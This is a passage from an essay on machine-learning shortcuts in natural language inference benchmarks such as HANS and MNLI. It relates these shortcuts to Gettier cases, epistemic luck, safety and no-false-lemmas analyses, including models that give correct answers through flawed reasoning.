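If MNLI contains too few counterexamples, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% as many as in the original training set. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To test whether BERT had only learned the templates, the researchers repeated the experiment several times, each time leaving some templates out of training and testing BERT on those. Some of what it had learned carried over. With the relevant template left out, BERT was still right 98% of the time on sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker," which does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker.

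With passive sentences, BERT learned a new shortcut instead. When the added training pairs included only passives that did not entail their hypotheses, it misclassified every passive that did. When they included only passives that entailed their hypotheses, it misclassified every passive that did not. It seems to have learned to give any passive sentence the label that passives had in the added pairs.

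The extra training had mixed results on comparisons, which HANS does not contain. The premises were sentences like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", and the hypotheses swapped the animals. When the premise did not entail the hypothesis, the training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length mattered because most HANS sentences are short.

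### Answering from the hypothesis alone

The overlap rule at least compares the two sentences, but in 2018, teams led by Adam Poliak and Suchin Gururangan showed that a classifier could do far better than chance on inference datasets without seeing the premise. Such a classifier, like the text-only model that answered questions about chest X-rays, has no access to the target feature.

The cause lies in how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, which is older than MNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Captions usually describe people doing things, and an easy way to write a false one is to say that the people are sleeping. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that 84% of the SNLI hypotheses they examined that contained "sleeping"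 were labeled as contradictions, as were 93% of those that contained "Nobody". Words such as "tall" and "sad", which add details not mentioned in the caption, are associated with the "neutral" label.

Proebsting and Poliak tested whether language models would write less predictable hypotheses than crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the crowd workers' instructions, then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. BERT scored 72% on the human-written set and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying that people were swimming. The word "swimming" appears in 16,281 of its hypotheses, including roughly a third of its contradictions. When Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for the human-written set, so a dataset can have accurate labels and still contain shortcuts.

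In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), Nick McKenna and colleagues found that language models also tend to judge a hypothesis entailed if their training text asserts it, whatever the premise. They called this *attestation bias*. Suppose the premise is "A tourist photographed the Eiffel Tower" and the hypothesis is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The hypothesis is true, and a model may have read it thousands of times, but it does not follow from the premise. If the premise were "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, near the Seine", the same bias would produce a correct answer.

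### Finding shortcuts automatically

A high score from hypotheses alone proves that a dataset contains a usable cue, but a model with access to both sentences may not rely on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separate the question of whether a cue exists from whether a model uses it, and they have a program propose the cues instead of relying on a researcher's hunch.

Their system first shows GPT-4o batches of MNLI examples without labels and asks for surface patterns, each written as a short pass-or-fail code test for sentence pairs. This produced 625 candidates. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the system kept those whose link with a label was present in both of two separate parts of the data, then selected the ten that scored best on strength, frequency and precision. Three of the ten were versions of word overlap. One of these, an overlap of more than half the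 words, appeared in 39% of the entailed pairs, which fits the idea that models learn a looser rule than full overlap.

The system then tests each pattern by having GPT-4o edit a sentence pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, the edit should lower the probability it gives the associated label. Removing the three overlap patterns lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Removing negations from the hypothesis lowered its probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points, as did removing words such as "never" and "nothing" that appeared in only one of the two sentences. This last pattern is close to the negation rule that might explain a correct answer to "I don't care".

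By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive initial training, on six. Neither model seemed to use the pattern with the strongest link to its label, which combined a word like "every" in the premise with a word like "never" in the hypothesis and made the odds of a contradiction ten times higher. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. That is true in principle, but the example is weak because the researchers had only 27 usable edits for this pattern, against 421 for negations. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negations, so the test may have been too small to detect the effect.

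When a pair contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. A human reviewer also found that, on a strict reading, 5 of 50 edited inference pairs no longer fit their original label.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain the classifiers. Their most successful method on HANS adds a small companion model that predicts the label only from which patterns are present. The training program combines the two models' predictions before computing the error, so the main model reduces the error little by repeating what the companion already gets right. The program also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HANS before and after retraining with this method, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs with different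 random seeds.

| HANS pairs | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not entailed, lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 90.2 ± 3.4 |
| Not entailed, subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 39.8 ± 6.8 |
| Not entailed, constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |
| All pairs | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

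BERT improved a great deal but still got most of the subsequence and constituent pairs wrong. RoBERTa did better without the treatment than BERT did with it. On lexical overlap, the standard deviation was 18.5 points, so training the same way can produce quite different models, as another team found with a hundred BERT models trained alike. The treatment may also have made BERT worse on entailed pairs. These make up half of HANS, so the averages imply that BERT's accuracy on them fell from about 99% to about 93%, although Ravuru and Srivastava put it above 97%.

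### Larger models and several cues at once

BERT and RoBERTa are small by present standards. The larger language models tested on HANS beat untreated BERT's 52.4%, but several score below untreated RoBERTa's 74.5%. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of tasks that included 10,000 MNLI examples. The model scored 84.3% on MNLI and 69.4% on HANS.

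They tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. If $Y$ is the correct answer and $B$ is a cue, the cue is useless for guessing when

$$H(Y \mid B) = H(Y),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. In other words, someone who learns whether the cue is present is no less uncertain about the answer. To get close to this, Llama rewrote some of its own training examples until each cue appeared about equally often with every answer. Its HANS score rose to 72.3%, while its MNLI score fell by half a point. Gemma 2 9B, trained on the same rewritten data, improved from 65.5% to 67.0%.

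Researchers can also test models on HANS with instructions alone, without special training. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73.7% for Gemma 3 27B and 76.2% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised Qwen's score to 79.8%. Qwen did about as well as the 2019 crowd workers, whose mistakes did not follow the overlap rule, but the total scores do not show whether Qwen's mistakes did.

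Sun, Kan and colleagues also tested whether single cues shift GPT-5.1's answers. They chose 3,000 MNLI pairs whose sentences were very similar in meaning, with equal numbers of each label. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them, although only 33.3% had that label. On pairs with very low similarity, it answered "neutral" for 44.0%. Similarity in meaning therefore still shifts its answers, though far less than word overlap shifted BERT's.

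Their main interest was in what happens when several cues point the same way. They built a test of 6,000 pairs in which five cues all suggest "entailment":

- the hypothesis is shorter than the premise
- the two sentences share most of their words
- they are similar in meaning
- one of them contains a word such as "might"
- the hypothesis uses "he" for someone whose job is usually done by men

A second test of the same size includes three of the five cues in each pair. Each test has equal numbers of the three labels, so random guessing would score 33%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the models answered directly and then when they reasoned in writing beforehand.

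| Model | Three cues, direct / reasoning | Five cues, direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 / 71.4 | 53.2 / 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 / 81.7 | 54.7 / 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 / 87.9 | 55.8 / 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 / 82.3 | 61.1 / 63.4 |

All four models did much worse with five cues than with three, and reasoning hardly helped when there were five. Sun, Kan and colleagues conclude that simple cues still mislead models in combination, even when the models can handle each cue alone.

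The five-cue test has a weakness, however. In all its neutral pairs, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Morgan, who has a mostly male job, and the hypothesis says that "he" did what Morgan did. The official label is "neutral" because Morgan might be a woman. Many readers would take "he" to mean Morgan and answer "entailment", which is reasonable if entailment only requires the hypothesis to be very probable. A model that read the sentences this way could score at most 67%, because a third of the pairs are neutral. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4% with reasoning, so this reading could account for nearly all its errors. It can't explain all the results, because the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailed pairs, and the contradictions don't depend on Morgan's sex.

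## Which kind of luck a shortcut involves: stopped clock, fake barns or mere statistics

A classifier that relies on the background answers "cow" when shown a photograph of a cow in a green field. The answer is correct, and the same rule is right for 95% of the pictures in the invented collection of cows and camels. But the answer is still defective, much like BERT's answer about the tourists who supported the authors. The classifier might be like Henry, who looks at a real barn among fakes, or like Alice, who reads a stopped clock at the right minute. Or it might never have had a justification, in which case its answer, like Dylan's guess about the jack of hearts, is not a Gettier case.

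### The comparison with Henry

Henry and the classifier both do well until the surroundings change. Henry would have been wrong a little further along the road, and the classifier would be wrong about a cow on a beach or a camel on a zoo lawn. If such cases could easily have come up, neither answer is safe.

But Henry is responding to a barn. If the owner had pulled it down the day before, Henry would have seen an empty field and not said "barn". The classifier was responding to the field, so it would still have output "cow" if the cow had not been in the picture.

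Better surroundings would also help Henry and the classifier in different ways. Without the fakes, Henry's way of identifying barns would be as good as anyone's. The classifier would stop making mistakes if no camels stood on grass and no cows stood on sand, but it still wouldn't be responding to cows.

Belleri and Coliva (2018), in *Gettier and Context*, distinguish the two cases by how the evidence is linked to the truth. Henry has evidence of a barn because there is a barn in front of him, so he deserves some credit for being right. Alice's clock would have shown two o'clock whatever the time was, so her evidence earns her no credit for being right. By this test, the cow classifier's case is closer to Alice's than to Henry's.

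Some shortcuts are closer to the barn case than grass is. A chest drain appears in an X-ray because a doctor found a collapsed lung, so the illness helped produce the cue. A classifier that responds to the drain is like someone who reads the diagnosis on the patient's chart. It couldn't have made the diagnosis itself, and it will be wrong if the drain is still in place after the lung has healed. The metal token that identified the hospital in the pneumonia scans has no such connection with any one patient's lungs.

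### The comparison with the stopped clock

Alice's clock kept time until it stopped, but the grass in the photographs never depended on the animal, so there was no connection to break. Alice's success is also far more surprising. A stopped twelve-hour clock shows the right minute for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, whereas someone who knew exactly how the classifier worked would still give odds of 19 to 1 that its next answer would be right.

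A shortcut can, however, become a stopped clock. Suppose a company sells the pneumonia classifier to a new group of hospitals, where the token is equally common on the scans of sick and healthy patients and so no longer predicts pneumonia. If the next patient with a token has pneumonia, the classifier is right by coincidence. A doctor who trusts it because of its earlier record is then in Alice's position. At the original hospitals, the same answer would not have been a coincidence of this kind.

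### Whether there was ever a justification

If justification requires evidence that the believer can bring to mind, the cow classifier has no justification, so its correct answers aren't Gettier cases. If justification means reliability, whether the classifier is justified depends on which photographs we count. Its rule of judging by the background is reliable on pictures like those in the collection, but not on pictures that pair animals and backgrounds at random.

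Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, argue that nothing in the world singles out one set of situations as the right one for judging reliability. They also doubt that reliability is enough for justification. In their example, two programs forecast the elbow angle of a robotic arm over about the next 2.5 seconds. One program's output rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other merely followed the current angle, but had the smaller error throughout the trial. If only accuracy mattered, the program that wasn't really predicting would have the better claim to knowledge. The example is less damaging to reliabilism than it looks, because a measure of error that penalized lateness might have reversed the order.

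It is easier to say which kind of luck affects the classifier's user, because she can cite its test score. Suppose she reasons that the classifier recognizes cows, that it has answered "cow", and that the picture therefore shows a cow. If the picture does show a cow but the classifier detects only grass, she has reached a true conclusion from a false premise, as Smith did when he relied on Jones getting the job. That is a Gettier case whether or not the model has any justification of its own. If she instead knows that the classifier detects only grass, and accepts its answer because 95% of such answers are right, she relies on no false premise and has good statistical evidence that the picture shows a cow.

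### Vandenburgh's argument

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the fullest argument for treating shortcuts as bets of this kind. He is concerned with the user's knowledge, and he holds that trusting an algorithm means treating its output as sufficient for belief. A reliabilist would allow such trust if the algorithm were accurate enough where people use it, but Vandenburgh thinks trust requires more.

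He imagines a Covid detector that is highly accurate in practice but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders, a cue like those DeGrave and colleagues found in real detectors. A doctor who believes its output has a justified belief that is usually true. But the case resembles a Gettier case because the output depends partly on how the patient happened to be positioned, which has nothing to do with Covid.

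Vandenburgh then points out that reading a clock is a reliable way to tell the time, and Alice fails to know the time because of bad luck in her environment, whereas the detector's dependence on luck is part of the process itself. He therefore suggests that the detector's case may be closer to belief on purely *statistical evidence*, as in a hypothetical lawsuit known as the Blue Bus case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company operates 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming the company on such evidence would produce many more true beliefs than false ones, but Vandenburgh holds that it would not produce knowledge, because the company's share of the buses does not bear directly on who caused this crash.

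He gives two further reasons for the comparison. The first is that background statistics alone can make a model reliable. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a negative result is right 98% of the time. The second is that training for accuracy can reward a model for using the wrong features, although he notes that it sometimes leads a model to the right ones.

Vandenburgh also uses the Blue Bus case to explain why he thinks the missing knowledge matters. A court with only this evidence should keep looking for witnesses and should not punish the company. A common explanation is that we need knowledge before we can stop inquiring or act. Many philosophers also hold that it is appropriate to believe something only when we know it. If so, he argues, an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

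Finally, he argues that these beliefs lack safety. If another company's bus had caused the crash, someone relying on the statistics would still blame Blue Bus. And if a healthy patient had been positioned like the Covid patients in the training images, the detector might have reported Covid.

The pneumonia classifier fits the Blue Bus comparison almost perfectly, because it relies on how common pneumonia is at each hospital. The cow classifier fits less well, because grass is a feature of the particular picture, while the Blue Bus company's share is the same for every crash in the city.

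### Is a good bet lucky?

The comparison with statistical evidence creates a problem for the idea that luck is what is wrong with a shortcut's answers. Belleri and Coliva discuss John, who believes that his lottery ticket will lose. It has a 99.99% chance of losing, and it does lose. Most people hesitate to say that he knew it would. Yet Belleri and Coliva argue that he was not right by luck, since losing was the most likely result. They suggest that he may instead lack strong enough evidence.

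Pritchard disagrees because he thinks John's true belief is lucky: a world in which he wins is very close to ours, differing only in how a few numbered balls fall. Belleri and Coliva reply that John wins in very few nearby worlds compared with the many in which he loses. The dispute corresponds to the difference between weak safety, which allows a few errors in nearby worlds, and strong safety, which allows none. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who justifiably believe their tickets will lose would know this if knowledge required only weak safety, but not if it required strong safety.

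The same holds for shortcuts. If the grass rule failed on one picture in 10,000, its correct answers would pass the weak test and might fail the strong one. If it never failed in any nearby case, they would pass both, but the classifier would still be no more responsive to cows. A lack of safety therefore explains what is wrong with a shortcut that could easily have failed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a shortcut that couldn't easily have failed has the same fault.

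Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* makes a similar point about people, using an example from Keith Lehrer. A man called True Temp has a thermometer that implants beliefs about the temperature in his mind, and they are always correct. His beliefs are safe, but their truth doesn't come from any cognitive ability of his. Pritchard once tried to analyse knowledge through safety alone, but now requires both safety and ability.

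### A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid

Vandenburgh's second imaginary detector is much closer to Henry's case. It reliably distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people, but it also diagnoses SARS as Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the detector is reliable and its diagnoses are safe. In a hospital where SARS is relatively common, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because the detector could easily have been given a SARS patient instead and returned the same result.

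We can suppose that this detector responds to changes in the lungs that both diseases cause. When it correctly diagnoses Covid, it does so because of what Covid has done to the patient. Henry likewise responds to a barn front, which real and fake barns share. In both cases, the risk of error comes from nearby lookalikes, and the same method would work well in a place without them. By contrast, the detector that relies on the space above the shoulders would use an irrelevant feature in any hospital.

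To explain why a SARS patient counts as a nearby possibility in one hospital and not in another, Vandenburgh treats the patient as a random draw from the local population. A possibility is nearby if it is likely enough, given the detector's output. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the detector reports Covid for everyone with either disease and for nobody else. If a hospital has $n_C$ patients with Covid and $n_S$ with SARS, then

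$$P(\text{SARS}\mid\text{detector reports Covid})=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_C}.$$

In a hospital with 999 Covid patients and one SARS patient, the probability that a randomly chosen patient has SARS is 0.1%. In a hospital with 700 Covid patients and 300 SARS patients, it is 30%. If we count a possibility as nearby when its probability is above 5%, a SARS patient is a remote possibility in the first hospital and a nearby one in the second.

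However, the threshold's result depends on how we group the errors. Suppose the detector also mistakes 20 other rare diseases for Covid, each of which accounts for 1% of its positive results. A fifth of its positive results are then wrong, but no single disease reaches 5%. The correct diagnoses are therefore safe if we count the diseases separately, but not if we count them together as "some other disease". Vandenburgh's proposal also needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities.

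The same kind of luck can affect people who look at pictures themselves. Vandenburgh suggests that if enough photographs on a social media site are fake, a user who sees a genuine one cannot know it is genuine without further evidence.

### Choosing the nearby situations

Vandenburgh gives two examples to show why the average pixel-by-pixel difference between two images can't determine which situations are nearby. Engineers already have ways to measure the distance between images, so it would be convenient if they could count everything below some limit $\epsilon$ as close.

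In the first, a patient is positioned a few centimetres to one side. This very small change in the world can produce a large distance between the images because their pixels no longer line up. In an extreme case, shifting a row of alternating black and white pixels by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the distance is as large as possible, although the pattern looks the same.

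In the second example, a patient with Covid has an X-ray. In another possible world, the patient doesn't have Covid, but a hacker has replaced the X-ray in the hospital's records with an image identical to the first. The distance between the two images is zero, yet many facts about the world differ between the two situations. The pixels also leave out facts outside the image, such as how many SARS patients were in the waiting room.

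Another approach is to change the target feature and keep the rest. If a model identifies a gull over water, one can put a warbler in front of the same water and see whether the model still labels the image "gull". If it does, Vandenburgh counts the original prediction as unsafe. He admits that animals and backgrounds aren't independent in nature, since habitat affects which animals live there. He treats them as independent anyway, partly because people can change each separately.

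This approach doesn't fit easily with his treatment of SARS. If warblers almost never appear over water where people use the model, the edited picture is as remote a possibility as a SARS patient in a hospital without SARS. Vandenburgh says that the warbler picture matters even if nobody will ever see one like it in practice. But he also says that a model needs to be robust only to the changes one expects in use, and he applies the same standard to inputs altered to fool a model. By that standard, the gull shortcut is safe on a coast where only gulls fly over the water, so its safety depends on the environment, just as the safety of Henry's belief does. To maintain that the shortcut's fault lies in the process, someone has to consider what the model responds to as well as how often it would go wrong.

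### Does Henry know?

So far the comparison with Henry has assumed that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have consistently implied this. John Greco shows how our judgment can change with people's purposes, in an example that Belleri and Coliva quote. If Henry is counting barns for a property tax that doesn't apply to fakes, we would not accept his claim to know that he sees a barn. If he is returning a cow to the only building on a farm, and it is a real barn, we most likely would.

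Most people without philosophical training also seem willing to say that Henry knows. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014) recruited 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. Participants read about Gerald, who drives with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses and the townspeople have put up fake house fronts for tourists. He points out a cow and a real house. Participants rated whether he knew he had seen the cow or whether he knew he had seen the house, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). The table gives the average ratings from the 169 participants who correctly answered two questions about the story.

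| Version or group | Knows he saw a cow | Knows he saw a house |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has not yet passed any fakes | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has already passed many fakes | 5.19 | 4.51 |
| Participants aged 30 or under | 4.93 | 4.89 |
| Participants over 30 | 5.34 | 3.64 |

The fakes lowered the ratings somewhat, but in both versions of the story the average for the house was still above the midpoint of 3. Passing many fakes made no significant difference. The older participants were much more doubtful about the house than the younger ones, but *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation* (Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm, 2021) found no effect of age. It tested the version with many fakes on 395 people, and 65.8% of them said that Gerald knew he had seen a house. A picture of the scene helped participants understand the story but didn't change their verdict.

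These surveys make it hard to test theories of knowledge by whether they imply that Henry doesn't know, though they don't settle whether he does. Colaço and colleagues take no position on that question. Details that should be irrelevant may also affect people's answers. *Registered Replication Report* (2024), a study by many laboratories of judgments about justified true belief, found that the size of the effect varied between stories and suggests that the character of the person in the story may matter.

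Some philosophers, including William Lycan, side with the majority of the public. Robust virtue epistemologists hold that true belief is knowledge whenever it is due to the believer's cognitive abilities. That condition excludes Alice but seems to include Henry, whose eyesight is working well.

Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, defends this view and denies that knowledge requires safety. He finds the usual argument for safety circular. Its supporters say that knowledge requires safety because this explains why Henry doesn't know. When asked why he doesn't know, they answer that he could easily have been wrong, which already assumes that knowledge requires safety.

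Guindon also argues from other achievements that exclude luck, such as holding a belief for the reasons that justify it. In an example by John Turri, two jurors have the same strong evidence against a defendant. Miss Proper weighs the evidence and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper reaches the same conclusion because she reads in her tea leaves that the evidence is strong. Only Miss Proper is justified in her belief, because Miss Improper's belief is connected to the evidence in the wrong way. Guindon argues that an achievement like Miss Proper's can exclude this kind of luck even if she could easily have failed. He says the same of morally worthy actions and thinks we should expect knowledge to be similar, though he concedes that this doesn't strictly follow. A defender of safety could reply that knowledge is special because people rely on one another for it, and someone who asks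 the way to a barn wants a guide who wouldn't easily have sent them to a fake.

Another awkward consequence of a strong safety theory is that someone can know one claim but not a second that follows from it. In a version of the case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, all the fake barns are red, while some of the real ones are blue. Mary looks at a blue barn. Her belief that it is a blue barn is safe, because there are no blue fakes, but her belief that it is a barn is not, so she would know only the first. The same would happen with Vandenburgh's detector in a hospital where all the SARS patients are children. A report of "Covid in an adult" would be safe, but a report of "Covid" for the same patient would not. Judging the method by all its nearby answers removes the discrepancy, but then the detector's mistakes about children prevent the doctor from knowing that the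 adult has Covid.

Not everyone accepts a choice between knowledge and ignorance. Belleri and Coliva leave it open whether Henry knows, since his luck counts against it even though he deserves credit. García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, argues that the example is ambiguous about which visual ability Henry has, and that once this is resolved, he has limited knowledge that there is a barn ahead. Pritchard needs Henry's success to be a genuine cognitive achievement that falls short of knowledge because of his surroundings. Carter argues that these two requirements are incompatible.

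### If Henry knows, what about the models?

If Henry knows, then a doctor in the hospital with many SARS patients may also know that her patient has Covid when the detector is right, even though 30% of its positive results are wrong. She would still be foolish to start treatment without another test. Anyone who accepts both points has to give up either the idea that knowing something is enough to act on it or Vandenburgh's use of knowledge as the measure of trust.

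Even if Henry knows that he is seeing a barn, the cow classifier's correct answers don't count as knowledge, because philosophers who drop safety still require success through ability, and the classifier has no ability to recognize cows. Ernest Sosa distinguishes between *apt* performance, which succeeds through competence, and performance that is merely accurate. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites his distinction when discussing AI systems that act correctly but give an incorrect explanation, and it classes their success as luck. But an engineer who drops safety loses a convenient test. She can test for safety by changing the inputs and looking for nearby errors, but to find out whether a success came from an ability, she also has to know what the model responded to.

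Describing an ability also means saying what it can distinguish. Jonathan Schaffer, whose view Belleri and Coliva discuss, holds that a person always knows one thing *rather than* another. Henry may know that he is looking at a barn rather than a haystack, but not that he is looking at a barn rather than a papier-mâché front. Similarly, the doctor may know from the detector that her patient has Covid rather than healthy lungs, but not that he has Covid rather than SARS, so she knows to order a test that distinguishes those two diseases. The background rule doesn't even let its user know that an animal is a cow rather than a camel, because it can't distinguish them when both are standing on grass.

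## Correct conclusions reached through false steps

Smith falsely believed that Jones would get the job, and he deduced something true from that belief. An image classifier states no intermediate claims, so it has no close equivalent to this false step. But a language model often writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question. Researchers call these steps a *chain of thought*, and a chain with a false step sometimes ends in a correct answer.

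### The wrong country and the right currency

Suppose someone asks a model which currency people now use in the country where Vincent van Gogh died. The model writes that van Gogh died in the Netherlands, that the Netherlands uses the euro, and that the answer is therefore the euro. Van Gogh actually died in France, so the answer is correct only because the two countries share a currency.

If the written steps really produced the answer, this is intervening luck. A mistake broke the link between the evidence and the fact, but the answer was still right because France and the Netherlands share a currency. If the model is usually right about where famous people died, a reliabilist can add that its false belief was justified, and the case then meets all of Gettier's conditions. Similar questions would expose the luck. Asked for the capital of the country where the person died, the model would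 say Amsterdam instead of Paris. If it tends to assume that people die where they were born, it would also place Karl Marx's death in Germany and answer "the euro" when the right answer is the pound.

Suppose the model instead writes that van Gogh died in Paris, that Paris is in France, and that France uses the euro. This chain also contains a falsehood, since he died in Auvers-sur-Oise, near Paris, but the mistake hardly seems to matter.

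### Harmless and fatal falsehoods

The no-false-lemmas condition rejects both chains because each reaches its answer through a false lemma, or intermediate conclusion. Michael Clark proposed a version of it in 1963, soon after Gettier's paper appeared, and Gilbert Harman later defended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Henry's belief about the barn satisfies the condition, as does James's belief about the dog. A defender could reply that James tacitly assumes that the thing in front of him is a dog. But if tacit assumptions count as lemmas, the condition will exclude much ordinary knowledge, since most people take something false for granted.

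In 2005 Ted Warfield argued that the condition excludes too much even when it covers only explicit premises. A speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are only 52. His premise is false, but surely he knows he has enough handouts. In Peter Klein's example, a man infers that he has an appointment on Monday from his belief that his secretary told him so on Friday. She actually told him on Thursday, but he still seems to know about the appointment.

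Ordinary people seem to agree with Warfield. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri found that people attribute knowledge to someone who infers a truth from a false premise, even when they judge the premise to be false and not known. In his example, a fan mistakes an actress's green dress for blue and concludes that it isn't red.

Martin Montminy replies in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* that such people know their conclusions despite the false premise, which isn't essential to their knowledge. The speaker's count also supports the true claim that there are roughly 53 people, which is enough for him to know his conclusion. Federico Luzzi objects that the speaker would reason in exactly the same way if his count were right, so it is odd to say his knowledge would then rest on the exact number but now rests on an approximation. Leonard (2024), in *Knowledge, false belief, and reductio*, offers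 a new kind of case in which the false belief is essential and no nearby truth seems available to replace it.

In the standard cases, though, the two sides agree about who knows, and their explanations suggest a working test. A false step is harmless if the evidence behind it also supports some truth that leads to the same conclusion. It prevents knowledge if correcting it would leave the conclusion without support. The speaker would still have had good reason to think he had enough handouts if he had learned of his miscount, but Smith would have had no reason to think that the winner had ten coins if he had learned that Jones would not get the job. Similarly, whatever led the model to place van Gogh's death in Paris probably also supports placing it in France, while the Dutch answer has no such support.

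### Wrong rules and errors that cancel

Arithmetic needs a different test, because a step usually has no separate body of evidence behind it. One can ask whether the same faulty procedure would give the right answer with other numbers.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 answers that real students gave to mathematics questions, with their explanations. One question asked for (−8) − (−5). Some students reasoned that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the numbers are negative, so the answer is −3. That is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. About 2% of the responses combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and 71% of those came from two questions whose numbers happened to make a common mistake give the right answer. An equation like 2*y* = 24 almost never produced such a response, because misunderstanding it doesn't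 lead to 12.

Two errors can also cancel. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and then that 80 × 0.2 = 12. Advani mentions only the first error, the use of 0.2 instead of 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the second step is also wrong, and its error offsets the first to give the correct answer. If the two errors were independent, they would rarely cancel on other problems. For 15% of 60, a rate of 0.2 would give 12, and the second error would have to remove 3 instead of 4 to reach the correct answer of 9.

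### How often small models do this

Advani tried to measure how common such answers are. He collected 10,734 written solutions from three small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. The questions came from ARC (school science), GSM8K (math word problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers whose reasoning he classed as flawed.

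| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average for the model | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

His headline figure of 50–69% is the range of the model averages. According to the main text, three larger language models scored every step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and a solution counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement was 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

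Under this cut-off, a four-step solution with one wrong step counts as flawed because its average is 0.75, but a five-step solution with one wrong step doesn't because its average is 0.8. If every step independently had a 10% chance of being wrong and no step were partly flawed, 34% of four-step solutions would count as flawed but only 8% of five-step solutions. The average also gives a harmless error the same weight as one that invalidates the solution. Advani suggests that Qwen's high rate may come from its longer solutions, which have more chances for error, but extra steps don't by themselves lower an average.

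The judges may also have been assessing whether the context supported each step rather than whether the step was true. The supplement includes a prompt for a yes-or-no judgment of whether the supplied context fully supports a step, so a true step that is absent from the context could fail. This might partly explain why the study also found higher scores when the models received reference material containing the relevant facts or solution steps. If the judges used that material as their context, a model could improve its score by repeating it. The supplement and the main text also differ on which judges were used and on the setting for the randomness of the models' output, so it isn't clear exactly which procedure produced the table.

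Other work gives reason to distrust automatic judges. Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on model-written mathematical solutions that people had checked. It detected 93.5% of the solutions with errors when the final answer was wrong, but 83% when the answer was right. On the students' work, it also raised about four false alarms for each real case. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that several cheaper judges were either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain models. Such bias would matter when comparing Qwen with Mistral. Missed errors would make Advani's percentages too low, and false alarms would make them too high. His study is good evidence that small models often give poor explanations for correct answers, but its percentages do not measure how often Gettier cases occur.

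### Correct answers and invalid proofs

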